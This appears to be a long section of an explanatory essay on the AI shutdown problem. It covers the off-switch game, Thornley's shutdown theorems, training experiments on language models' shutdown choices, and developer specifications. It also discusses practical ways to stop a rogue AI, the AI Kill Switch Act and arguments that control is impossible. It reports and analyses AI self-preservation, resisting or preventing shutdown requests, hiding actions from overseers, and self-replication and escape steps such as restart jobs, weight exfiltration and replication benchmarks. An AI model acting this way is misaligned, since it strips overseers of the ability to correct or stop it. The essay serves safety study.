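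If the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, acting without asking is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, so it now defers only if e is below about 0.04.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 17% |
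| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.982 | 9.99 | 0.08% |

The robot's deference therefore depends on its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with any real doubt about the action strictly prefers to leave the switch to a human who never errs, and that a robot with no doubt will defer only if the human never errs. Sometimes people want a machine that doesn't defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a superhuman system will often be confident that it knows better than the person at the switch, and then it has almost none of this reason to defer. The reason also weakens as the system learns what people want.

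Two qualifications favour the robot. The table assumes that people err equally often whatever the stakes, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. They also point out that a robot may know exactly what a person wants but not know something she does, such as that the bridge ahead is closed.

The human's choice must also depend on whether the action is good. If the robot treats the switch as something that goes off at random, waiting is never better than the best of its other options. The coffee robot's 5% chance of shutdown was random in this way, so the robot learned nothing from the possibility that somebody might want it to stop.

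### Why deference is not guaranteed

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts one of Russell's examples. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, Rob does better to book without asking.

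Rob might mishear her, which engineers could perhaps fix. But people also lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves and perhaps for strategic reasons. Neth thinks designers could not safely build an agent to ignore the possibility of such lies, because it would understand people too poorly to be very useful.

He also shows that wanting to hear an answer is different from deferring to it. In the +10 or −8 example, suppose the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 95% and the human errs 10% of the time. If she says stop, the robot's estimate falls only to 68%, and carrying on is still worth about 4.2. The robot has no reason to avoid hearing her answer if it can carry on anyway, but if her answer takes effect automatically, it has a reason not to ask.

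Neth also questions whether an agent would always want to learn. The game relies on the same reasoning as I. J. Good's theorem that free information can never make a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Correct updating also takes so much computation that real systems can only approximate it, and a sensible agent would allow for errors in its own updating.

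His most damaging point is that once people can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs about their preferences. Getting those beliefs right is presumably as hard as writing down the right objective. The game was attractive because designers would not have to write one down, since an uncertain robot would defer to people until it learned.

Neth accepts that such a robot might defer most of the time, but replies that one failure could be irreversible and that nobody has given good reasons to think failures would be extremely rare. His argument refutes the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference. A robot that asks whenever it is in serious doubt is still much better than one with a fixed objective, which has no reason to ask.

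### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley sets a more limited task. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause that press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often fail at this task.

In the theorem that Thorstad examines, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make someone more likely to press it. The agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

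In the coffee robot example, suppose there is a 5% chance that someone presses the off button, and the robot can lower this to 1% or press the button itself. If running is worth 100 and being off is worth 0, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 95, and lowering the chance has an expected value of 99. If being off is worth 150 instead, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 102.5, and pressing it is worth 150. The robot has a reason to interfere unless running and being off are worth the same, and Armstrong's correcting term was meant to make them equal.

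Most of Thornley's assumptions require the agent to be consistent. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, doesn't mind swapping one result in a gamble for an equally good one, and plans by predicting its own later choices. The most contentious assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

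Thorstad objects that an agent can prefer to continue and still prefer to stop once someone asks. For example, his dog prefers to eat what it picks up on a walk, but when told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. Thornley's theorem is about what an agent prefers when no one has asked it to stop, but the off switch matters most when someone has.

A request to stop could persuade an agent by changing its beliefs. Suppose the agent expects a payoff of 100 from carrying on and has ignored the possibility of a disaster with a payoff of −10,000. If an emphatic request raises its estimate of the probability of disaster to 2%, the expected payoff from carrying on falls to −102, and the agent does better to stop. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, so Neth's criticism applies here too. An agent that thinks it understands the situation better than its operator might raise its estimate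 to only 0.1%, and then it would carry on.

The agent might instead care directly about doing what people ask. It would no longer be indifferent to tampering, because tampering after a request is disobedience. This doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty, but the agent may still have a reason to prevent requests. Suppose it would lose 200 by disobeying a request and can gain 100 by carrying on. If somebody asks it to stop, it stops and gets nothing. If it can keep anyone from asking, perhaps by hiding what it is doing, it gets its 100 without disobeying anybody. Thorstad's own version of the problem requires that agents not prevent requests.

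He could answer that an agent which respects people would also respect their wish to be able to ask it to shut down. A technical answer is also possible. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a method from Hudson (2025) that changes the training environment so that agents act as if they could reject any shutdown request without losing anything, but accept the request once it comes. Such an agent would have no reason to keep people from asking.

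Thornley doubts that developers could directly train agents to dislike tampering with shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that developers need to do so only if the agents are otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. He accepts that agents will sometimes fail to do what people want, but thinks this is very different from being that indifferent to people. He notes that his dog is disobedient too, "but he will not eat me". The comparison is reassuring about agents that are roughly on people's side, but Thornley wants a safeguard for the case where training has gone wrong and they aren't.

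### No preference about how long to run

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent prefers delivering 50 cups in an hour to delivering 40 in an hour, but has no preference between either of these and delivering 100 cups in two hours.

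On a behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Lacking a preference differs from Armstrong's indifference, because an indifferent agent would start to prefer either option if a small bonus were added to it. An agent with no preference between a one-hour history and a two-hour history may still have none after a small bonus is added to the second.

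Thornley proves that such an agent, if it meets some other conditions, will never give up anything to change how long it is likely to run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* illustrates this with an AI system that is summarising a legal case and faces two possible shutdown times. The system can spend some of its time on a script that makes the later one more likely.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
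|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

A system that maximises its expected score writes the script. Thornley's agent compares only histories of the same length, and the script makes its work worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so it doesn't interfere with shutdown. This doesn't require the agent to trust its operators or share their aims.

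The guarantee covers only interference that requires the agent to give something up. As first described, the coffee robot could disable its switch without using any time or resources, and this principle doesn't rule that out. In practice, resisting people nearly always takes some time or resources that the agent could have used for its work. The principle also doesn't forbid an agent to create other agents that might outlast it. In a comment on the research, one of the investigators replies that exact copies would share the original's lack of preference, and that an agent which won't use resources to avoid shutdown won't use them to hide such attempts either.

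*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also proposes agents with gaps in their preferences. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a human, and requires that blocking shutdown is never the system's best move when people want it off. Non-Archimedean utilities rank one value so far above another that no amount of the lesser makes up for losing the greater. A coffee robot that ranked obedience above coffee in this way would leave its off switch alone whether its job was to make one cup or a million, which no fixed penalty for disobedience can ensure.

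### Training on grids and on language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce such gaps. Their simplest agents move around a grid collecting coins of different values. The game ends after a set number of steps, but each grid contains a button that delays the end.

The researchers had each agent play the same grid 32 times in a row and changed the reward in two ways. First, they divided the agent's score by the best possible score for a game of that length, so a perfect short game earns as much as a perfect long one. Second, they reduced the reward each time the agent repeated a length. If each repetition multiplies the reward by 0.9, an agent that has played three long games and one short one gets 0.73 of the usual reward for another long game and 0.9 for another short one, apart from an adjustment that is the same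 for both. The agent can't tell from the grid which game in the series it is playing, so it can't alternate. It does best by choosing a length at random and then playing as well as it can.

On new grids, agents with an ordinary reward always chose one length. The specially trained agents scored about 0.75 on a measure of randomness where 0 means always making the same choice and 1 means choosing evenly. For a single grid, 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time. These agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, by 11% with one training method and 17% with another. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that randomness kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

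The results for language models have been less stable. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported that their model showed nearly the maximum randomness. On 7 October they announced that the order in which the options appeared had partly caused some of those results. They repeated the experiments with bigger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering. The new randomness scores were between 0.65 and 0.88, still far above those of ordinary models.

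They also gave the models problems like the legal summary, which were unlike anything in the training. The table shows the share of answers in which the model gave something up to change its chances of shutdown. In the last two columns, doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

| Model | Ordinary training | Special training | Ordinary training, small gain | Special training, small gain |
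|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

Under Thornley's principle, every column would be 0%. The training brought all four models closer to that, but on the main test each still gave something up to influence its shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more. It is encouraging that training the models only on choices between fixed lengths changed their choices between gambles at all.

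The training seems to have taught the models something specific about shutdown, rather than just making every answer more random. Randomness would push the rates towards 50% but not below it, and Qwen's fell to 44.6%, though Granite's fell only just below 50%. The models also continued to choose sensibly on other questions. They still changed their shutdown chances in at least 95% of answers where doing so improved the work and had no downside, and they hardly ever gave anything up to be shut down earlier. However, the models were only answering questions, and none of them had an actual off switch to tamper with.

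### The dispute over performance

Thorstad argues that this safety has a serious drawback. He compares the agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he would rather have kept the money whether or not he is jailed. The man forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley's agent likewise does its best for each possible shutdown time without considering that it could get more done by staying on longer.

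In Thorstad's example, an agent has time to collect one coin in a short game, or two if it presses the button to lengthen the game. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while an agent that chooses the length evenly at random averages 1.5. Thorstad notes that a larger prize in the long game makes the loss as large as you like. This is true of the number of coins lost, but with two lengths the agent can't lose more than half of what it could have collected, because it still plays the long game half the time. With ten lengths and a prize only in the longest, it could lose up to 90%.

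The 11% and 17% improvements don't address his point, because Cullen and colleagues measured performance relative to the game length the agent chose. An agent that always ended the game early and picked up the only coin within reach would get a perfect score. They acknowledge that expected coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they rejected that measure because an agent that scores well on it has to prefer longer games, and that preference could lead it to resist shutdown.

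Their better reply is that agents in real use seldom choose how long they will run. Almost anything an agent does leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown, so it never has to pick a length at random. It only declines to give anything up for more time. In the legal example, the agent loses 0.4 points out of 5.5, or about 7%, as a result. Companies could often avoid that loss by having ordinary software, rather than the agent, renew the server. But the researchers have yet to measure how much useful work such agents do in realistic settings.

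Whether the drawbacks of this training are acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks researchers have accepted serious drawbacks before establishing that the problem exists. Defenders reply that the training is meant for agents whose goals have come out wrong without anyone noticing. Thornley expects a lack of preference about how long an agent runs to be easier to instil than good values, because it is simple and because trainers can observe how long the agent runs but not its goals. If it turns out to be equally hard to instil, as Cullen and colleagues admit it may, the safeguard is likely to fail in the same systems that need it.

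### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave and train them accordingly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives very high priority to not undermining people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. The constitution allows Claude to object and to refuse work it finds wrong, but not to resist by lying, sabotage or copying itself elsewhere. If someone steals the model, Claude is supposed to stop helping but still not resist shutdown.

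Anthropic wants this commitment to hold whether or not Claude finds the reasons for it convincing, and accepts that Claude will sometimes comply when resisting would have been right. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a robot stops deferring once it is sure enough that it is right. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude is more like Thorstad's dog, which may want to keep eating something but drops it when told.

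The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to adopt self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources as ends in themselves. The model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec. Any grant of autonomy must also include a time at which the agent stops unless the user renews the grant.

The words "as ends in themselves" exclude cases like that of the coffee robot, which disabled its switch only as a means to deliver coffee. OpenAI's time limit and its rules about obeying instructions cover many of these cases, but Anthropic's wording covers them more directly because it forbids resisting shutdown whatever the motive.

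Neither document can guarantee what a trained model does. Fable 5's results in the tests by Biyani and colleagues suggest that a rule about accepting shutdown from the right people works only if the model can identify them.

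## Switching off or destroying a system that does not cooperate

Turing (1951) said in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC Radio talk, that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Russell treats turning off the power as a plan that would fail, but Turing mentioned it only as a concession and didn't claim that it would work. In another lecture that year, he expected machines to take control at some stage.

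The idea was reasonable in 1951. Manchester, where Turing worked, had received its Ferranti Mark 1 computer that February. Hardly any other computer in the world could have run its programs, so anyone who controlled its electricity could have stopped them by cutting the power.

LeCun made a similar argument at the end of his 2019 reply to Russell, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs make it vulnerable to physical attack. The attacker needn't be clever, he argued, since even a virus can kill a person. He also wrote that a second machine with similar computing resources, designed only to neutralise an evil superintelligent one, "will win every time" because specialised machines always beat general ones.

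### What there is to switch off

An AI agent today usually consists of a program on one computer, a set of accounts and passwords, and a model whose weights sit on servers in one or more data centres, whereas the Ferranti was a single object. People can try to stop the agent at any of these levels, and it would need something different to survive at each.

| What people stop | How they stop it | What the system would need to carry on |
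|---|---|---|
| The running program | End the process | Another program that restarts it |
| Its accounts and access | Cancel its passwords, keys and payments | Other accounts, or money of its own |
| The data centre | Shut down the servers or cut the power | Its weights and suitable hardware elsewhere |
| Copies elsewhere | Find and delete each one | Time unnoticed, and a way to keep paying for or stealing computing |

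A program can easily survive the end of its process if a job is set up to restart it. The OpenAI assistant that learned of its coming shutdown considered setting up such a job. But a restarted program still depends on a model. Most agents are small programs that send text to a model on a company's servers and carry out the reply. If such an agent copies its program to 1,000 computers, all 1,000 copies may depend on the same account, and the company can stop them together by cancelling it. Reports that an AI system has "copied itself" can therefore describe very different dangers, depending on whether it copied the small program or the model's weights.

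A model's weights, the numbers inside it, are harder to move. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. Copying that over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying takes more than eleven days, which gives people far longer to notice. Running the copy then requires specialised hardware with enough memory, and somebody has to pay for the electricity. LeCun's remark about size and needs is a fair description of today's largest models, but it is much less reassuring about models whose weights are public, because anyone with the hardware can already run a copy that the original developer can't switch off.

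Once working copies are running in many places, deleting them all at once is difficult. If people have a 99% chance of finding each copy, and the chances are independent, they will find all of 100 copies only 37% of the time. But they don't have to succeed in one sweep. Suppose the copies double every week and people then delete 60% of them. The number falls by a fifth each week, so 1,000 copies shrink to less than one, on average, after 31 weeks. If people delete only 40%, the number grows by a fifth each week. To eliminate the system, people have to delete copies faster than it can replace them, even when the copies left are mostly the ones that hide best.

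People also have to realise that they are fighting an AI. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played the president's senior security advisers meeting during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker was a key need because the international response depended on it. A government that suspects a foreign state may spend the first days preparing to retaliate instead of looking for servers to shut down.

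### Whether today's systems could spread

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured many of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. In *RepliBench* (2025), its researchers Black, Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining the model's weights, running them on new computers, acquiring resources, and staying in operation on those computers. Models could already rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights out of simple set-ups, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving fast.

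Later in 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed that success rates on its replication tests in controlled settings had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several such steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

Simple arithmetic shows how both findings can be true. If an escape takes five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, and any failure alerts the operator, the whole attempt succeeds about 8% of the time. If the chance for each step rises to 95%, the whole attempt succeeds 77% of the time. A fairly modest improvement on tests of the individual steps can turn an unlikely escape into a likely one. The real steps won't have equal or independent chances of success, and defenders will watch some steps more closely than others.

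Newer evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves is mixed. Concordia AI found in 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had only a limited ability to do this. But Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems broke into other machines to copy themselves, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that such systems can now break into a real company's computers. To replicate and outlast OpenAI's servers, those agents would also have needed their weights and somewhere to run them.

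To escape and survive, a system would need both the ability and the inclination, and it can have one without the other. The experiments by Potter and colleagues show that a model may choose to copy weights when it has access to them, and the British tests show how far models can get when someone asks them to try. Nobody has publicly documented a system that kept itself running on its own weights against its developer's efforts to stop it.

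### Attacking a system that has spread

LeCun's physical attack should work well against a system in one known building. A system that has copied itself around the world would be harder to stop. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, examined what the United States could do about such a system. He assumed that it posed an imminent and catastrophic danger and could survive without human maintainers. He considered only measures that might reach the whole world and that the United States could take quickly and alone.

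Vermeer's most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids below. Each pulse would be strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres beneath the explosion. He estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

Nobody knows how much damage even an electromagnetic pulse would do, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting one off. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field strength inside tenfold, and large computing centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The power grid is probably easier to damage than the servers, but people need it too. An AI system with shielded robots or backups might recover, while its opponents would have lost the power, computers and telecommunications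 they needed to fight it.

Other nuclear powers would also see American warheads exploding over their territory. Unless the United States had warned them and they believed the warning, this would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could hold at once, especially for a worldwide attack.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive and would stop copies from coordinating or spreading, if it worked. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

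- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell one another how to reach each block of addresses. If the largest network companies withdrew that information together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable system might find its way through smaller networks.
- **Names.** Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of the system that turns web addresses into numbers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored records ran out. An AI system could save the numbers and do without the names.
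- **Cables and exchanges.** More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables carry traffic between networks. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Cutting every connection in time would be impossible.

All three are more certain to affect people than the system. Domain names exist because people find numeric addresses hard to remember. The internet also carries bank payments, traffic control, public-safety messages and the instructions that run factories and power stations. A shutdown would only contain the copies, and people would still have to find and delete them without using the internet to organise the search.

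Vermeer calls his study preliminary, and its scope is narrow. He left out cutting the power to data centres because that is a local measure, though he thinks it would probably work better than an electromagnetic pulse if authorities knew where the system was. He also left out plans that countries agree on in advance, which he concludes could allow quick local and national action instead of a desperate global response. His findings therefore suggest that a system would be hard to destroy after it has spread, but they do little to weaken LeCun's first suggestion for a system that hasn't.

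### Sending another machine after it

Zador imagined "protector robots" that would be at least as well armed as other robots and whose only purpose would be to stop them from killing people. Russell called the idea terrifying. Bengio took Russell's objection to be that the protectors would carry weapons and could have the wrong objectives too. LeCun answered that defensive AI would be more like the police than an army and would have jurisdiction only over AI systems.

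That answer describes what the designers would want. If Russell is right that designers often get objectives wrong, writing "AI systems only" into the defender's objective doesn't guarantee that it will respect that limit. A defender might also harm people while staying within the limit. If the rogue system is running on a hospital's computers, wiping them would also endanger the patients.

A system built to stop a rogue AI has to deal with whatever the AI tries, including new software, bribery and false reports to the system's operators. The broader the threat, the less specialised the system can be. LeCun's rule that specialised machines beat general ones holds in chess, where a dedicated engine easily beats a general language model, but chess has fixed rules and the engine never has to look for its opponent.

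Vermeer considers two kinds of defender. *Digital vermin* would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. *Hunter/killer AI* would look for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter/killer AI would have to be capable enough to beat an adaptable opponent yet remain under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible, because restrictions that keep it safe could also make it lose.

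A kill switch for the vermin has a similar drawback. It would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. Vermeer suggests that in a sufficiently bad crisis people might leave the switch out, which would mean fighting the rogue AI with a self-spreading program that they could not switch off either.

Still, the defenders would have more than the "similar" resources that LeCun's claim requires. A rogue system may have to steal computing power from scattered devices while their owners try to remove it, whereas the hunter could use whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, and he considers AI tools more promising than the nuclear or internet options. But nobody has built such a hunter, and it might protect its target, as models did in Potter's experiments, so LeCun's claim that it "will win every time" is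 a guess.

### A switch that costs too much to use

People may choose not to switch off a system even if the switch works and the system doesn't resist. Russell gave an early example in the thread, saying that Facebook's content-selection system could not be switched off because it worked inside a corporation designed to maximise profit. The company's engineers could have stopped the servers, but that would have stopped the business. However, as LeCun had pointed out, Facebook had already changed the system's objective, so an owner can sometimes correct a system it depends on too much to switch off. This helps only if the system can be trusted to keep running while it is being corrected.

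The more it costs to switch off a system, the surer people need to be that it has gone wrong. Suppose a rogue system would do $50 billion worth of damage. If switching it off costs $5 million, people should do so once they think the chance that it has gone wrong is above 0.01%. If banks, hospitals and power companies have come to rely on it and a shutdown costs $5 billion, the threshold rises to 10%. Early evidence of a problem is usually ambiguous, so people could leave a heavily used system running through months of warning signs that would have led them to switch off a less useful one at once.

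A docile system can become this hard to do without just by doing its job well. A system with a reason to avoid shutdown could make itself indispensable on purpose, without breaking a rule or tampering with its off switch, so people watching for sabotage would see only good work.

Governments can also depend on AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market, and has bristled at anything that might hinder it. A government with this view would have economic and competitive reasons not to order a leading system off, in addition to any engineering difficulties.

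Unlike a hidden copy, dependence is visible in advance, and people can reduce it. A hospital that can return to an older program within an hour would lose much less in a shutdown. If such backups cut the cost in the example from $5 billion to $500 million, the threshold falls from 10% to 1%. But backups cost money every year, even if a shutdown never comes.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the Department of Homeland Security would give the order, and the company, not the government, would carry it out.

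The bill applies to an AI system if developing it used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to outsiders, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

The department could issue an emergency order after a *covered incident*, such as a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage also counts. Sabotaging a shutdown counts even if nobody is hurt, so the behaviour that Palisade found in its maths tests could be grounds for an order if it happened in ordinary use.

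Under the bill, the response must be proportionate. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. These provisions are meant to address dependence on the system, but the department would only have to consider them.

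A company could ask the department for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request wouldn't suspend the order. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is about fifteen times the daily revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, it is about 15% of daily revenue, which might not deter one that thinks it is close to beating its rivals.

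The bill deals mainly with the first three levels of stopping, where the company controls the program, the accounts and the servers. It would do little about copies elsewhere, including models that criminals have downloaded and modified. An emergency order would also require the company to preserve the weights. Investigators need them to find out what went wrong, but the weights are also the most dangerous part of the system and would need guarding.

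The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's lawyers could argue on either ground that the bill wouldn't have applied. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an attack on another company is no longer controlled. But the bill still wouldn't cover a model that wasn't offered to outsiders. The testing exclusion protects useful research, since testers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it. As written, though, the bill may leave out the models that companies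 are still testing, which are the ones they understand least.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't, somebody will have to introduce it again. Lieu will then be in a better position, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him chair of their caucus. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with support in both parties, but the law firm considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain while the president is a Republican.

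### Whether control is impossible in principle

Some researchers think it is mathematically impossible for any law or engineering to guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on a theorem that Turing proved in 1936.

Turing asked whether one program could examine any other program and its input and always determine correctly whether that program would eventually finish or run for ever. This is the *halting problem*. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run for ever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and finish if the checker predicted that it would run for ever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

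Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm as follows.

1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I, sealed off so that T itself can't affect anyone. If T finishes, the new program then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes on I, and otherwise it never does.
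4. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

The proof is valid, but it isn't specific to superintelligence, since T could be a badly written payroll program. In the 1980s, Fred Cohen used similar reasoning to show that no program can detect every computer virus without error, yet antivirus software is still useful.

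The theorem rules out a general test that is right about every possible program, but it allows tests that are right about some. For example, a program that adds two numbers and stops clearly will not run forever. A careful operator could use a test that returns "safe" only when it has a proof and "don't know" otherwise, and run only programs that pass. Engineers have produced proofs of this kind for particular designs, including seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that its code does what its specification requires by keeping the program small and writing it with the proof in mind.

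This is less reassuring for language models, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. No one can currently prove that such a model will never harm people, so a careful operator would get "don't know" for every model that matters. This is because current engineering is limited and "harm" is much harder to specify than the behaviour of an operating system, not because of the halting problem. A different design might do better.

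Real computers also have limited memory, whereas the theorem is about idealised machines that never run out. In principle, a checker could therefore follow a real computer through every state it can be in and detect when it starts to repeat itself. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, which is far too many to check, so a perfect test is still impractical.

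A power switch works without such a test. If someone cuts the electricity to the computer running the program in step 2 after five minutes, the program stops, whether or not T would ever have finished. A timer that turns every system off after an hour works equally well, even if nobody knows what the system was about to do. The theorem matters for deciding when to press the switch, because no alarm can be right about every program. People who wait for proof of danger may therefore act too late, and those who act without proof will sometimes stop a harmless system.

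Alfonseca and colleagues define containment strictly, as letting a superintelligence run freely while it is harmless and stopping it before it does any harm. They assume that the superintelligence can run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. They are right that no containment procedure can always work under those conditions. A designer can avoid the conditions by limiting what the system may run and what it can affect, though each restriction makes it less useful.

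The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader case in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He gathers impossibility results from several fields and argues that anyone who builds a superintelligence should first show that it can be controlled, which nobody has done. His case also rests on what "control" could mean, which he illustrates with a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop.

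- Under *explicit control*, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit control*, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under *aligned control*, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a service station.
- Under *delegated control*, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it thinks exercise would be good for him.

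With each step down the list, the car becomes more helpful and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy argues that no option on the list gives people both safety and full control. The off-switch game has the same trade-off between obeying people and using good judgement.

But the trade-off doesn't rule out keeping a way to stop the car. A passenger might let it choose the route, the speed and even the destination, and still have a brake that it can't override. Using the brake on a motorway could cause a crash, so its value depends on his judgement, and a superintelligent car might talk him out of using it. These are serious objections to relying on the brake, but they don't prove that it can't work.

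Yampolskiy also points out that a perfectly obedient machine can't obey the order "disobey", because obeying would mean disobeying. This proves that no machine can follow every possible order, but people who only want to be able to turn an AI system off don't need it to follow every order.

Yampolskiy's argument from prediction is stronger. To work out exactly what a superintelligence would do in every situation, people would have to be as intelligent as it is, so they can't check all its plans in advance. Chess players can't predict the next move of an engine that is better than they are, but they can predict that it will win, and they can switch it off whenever they like. So people can control a system without predicting exactly what it will do, at least when the system can't take the switch into account. If it can plan around the switch, people also have to predict its countermeasures,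 and Yampolskiy's argument is strong in that case.

He also worries about how small risks add up. If a system has a 0.1% chance every year of escaping control irreversibly, the chance that it never does so in 1,000 years is only 37%, and over a long enough time escape is almost certain. This assumes the risk stays constant. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every year as engineers learn, the chance of never losing control is about 98%. Nobody knows which pattern superhuman AI would follow. The risk could also rise, since each new system may be more capable than the people and machines that have to contain it.

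Yampolskiy still sees value in safety work. He thinks AI may never be completely safe but that people can make it safer in proportion to the effort they put in. He would prefer them to build narrow tools for particular problems instead of a general superintelligence.

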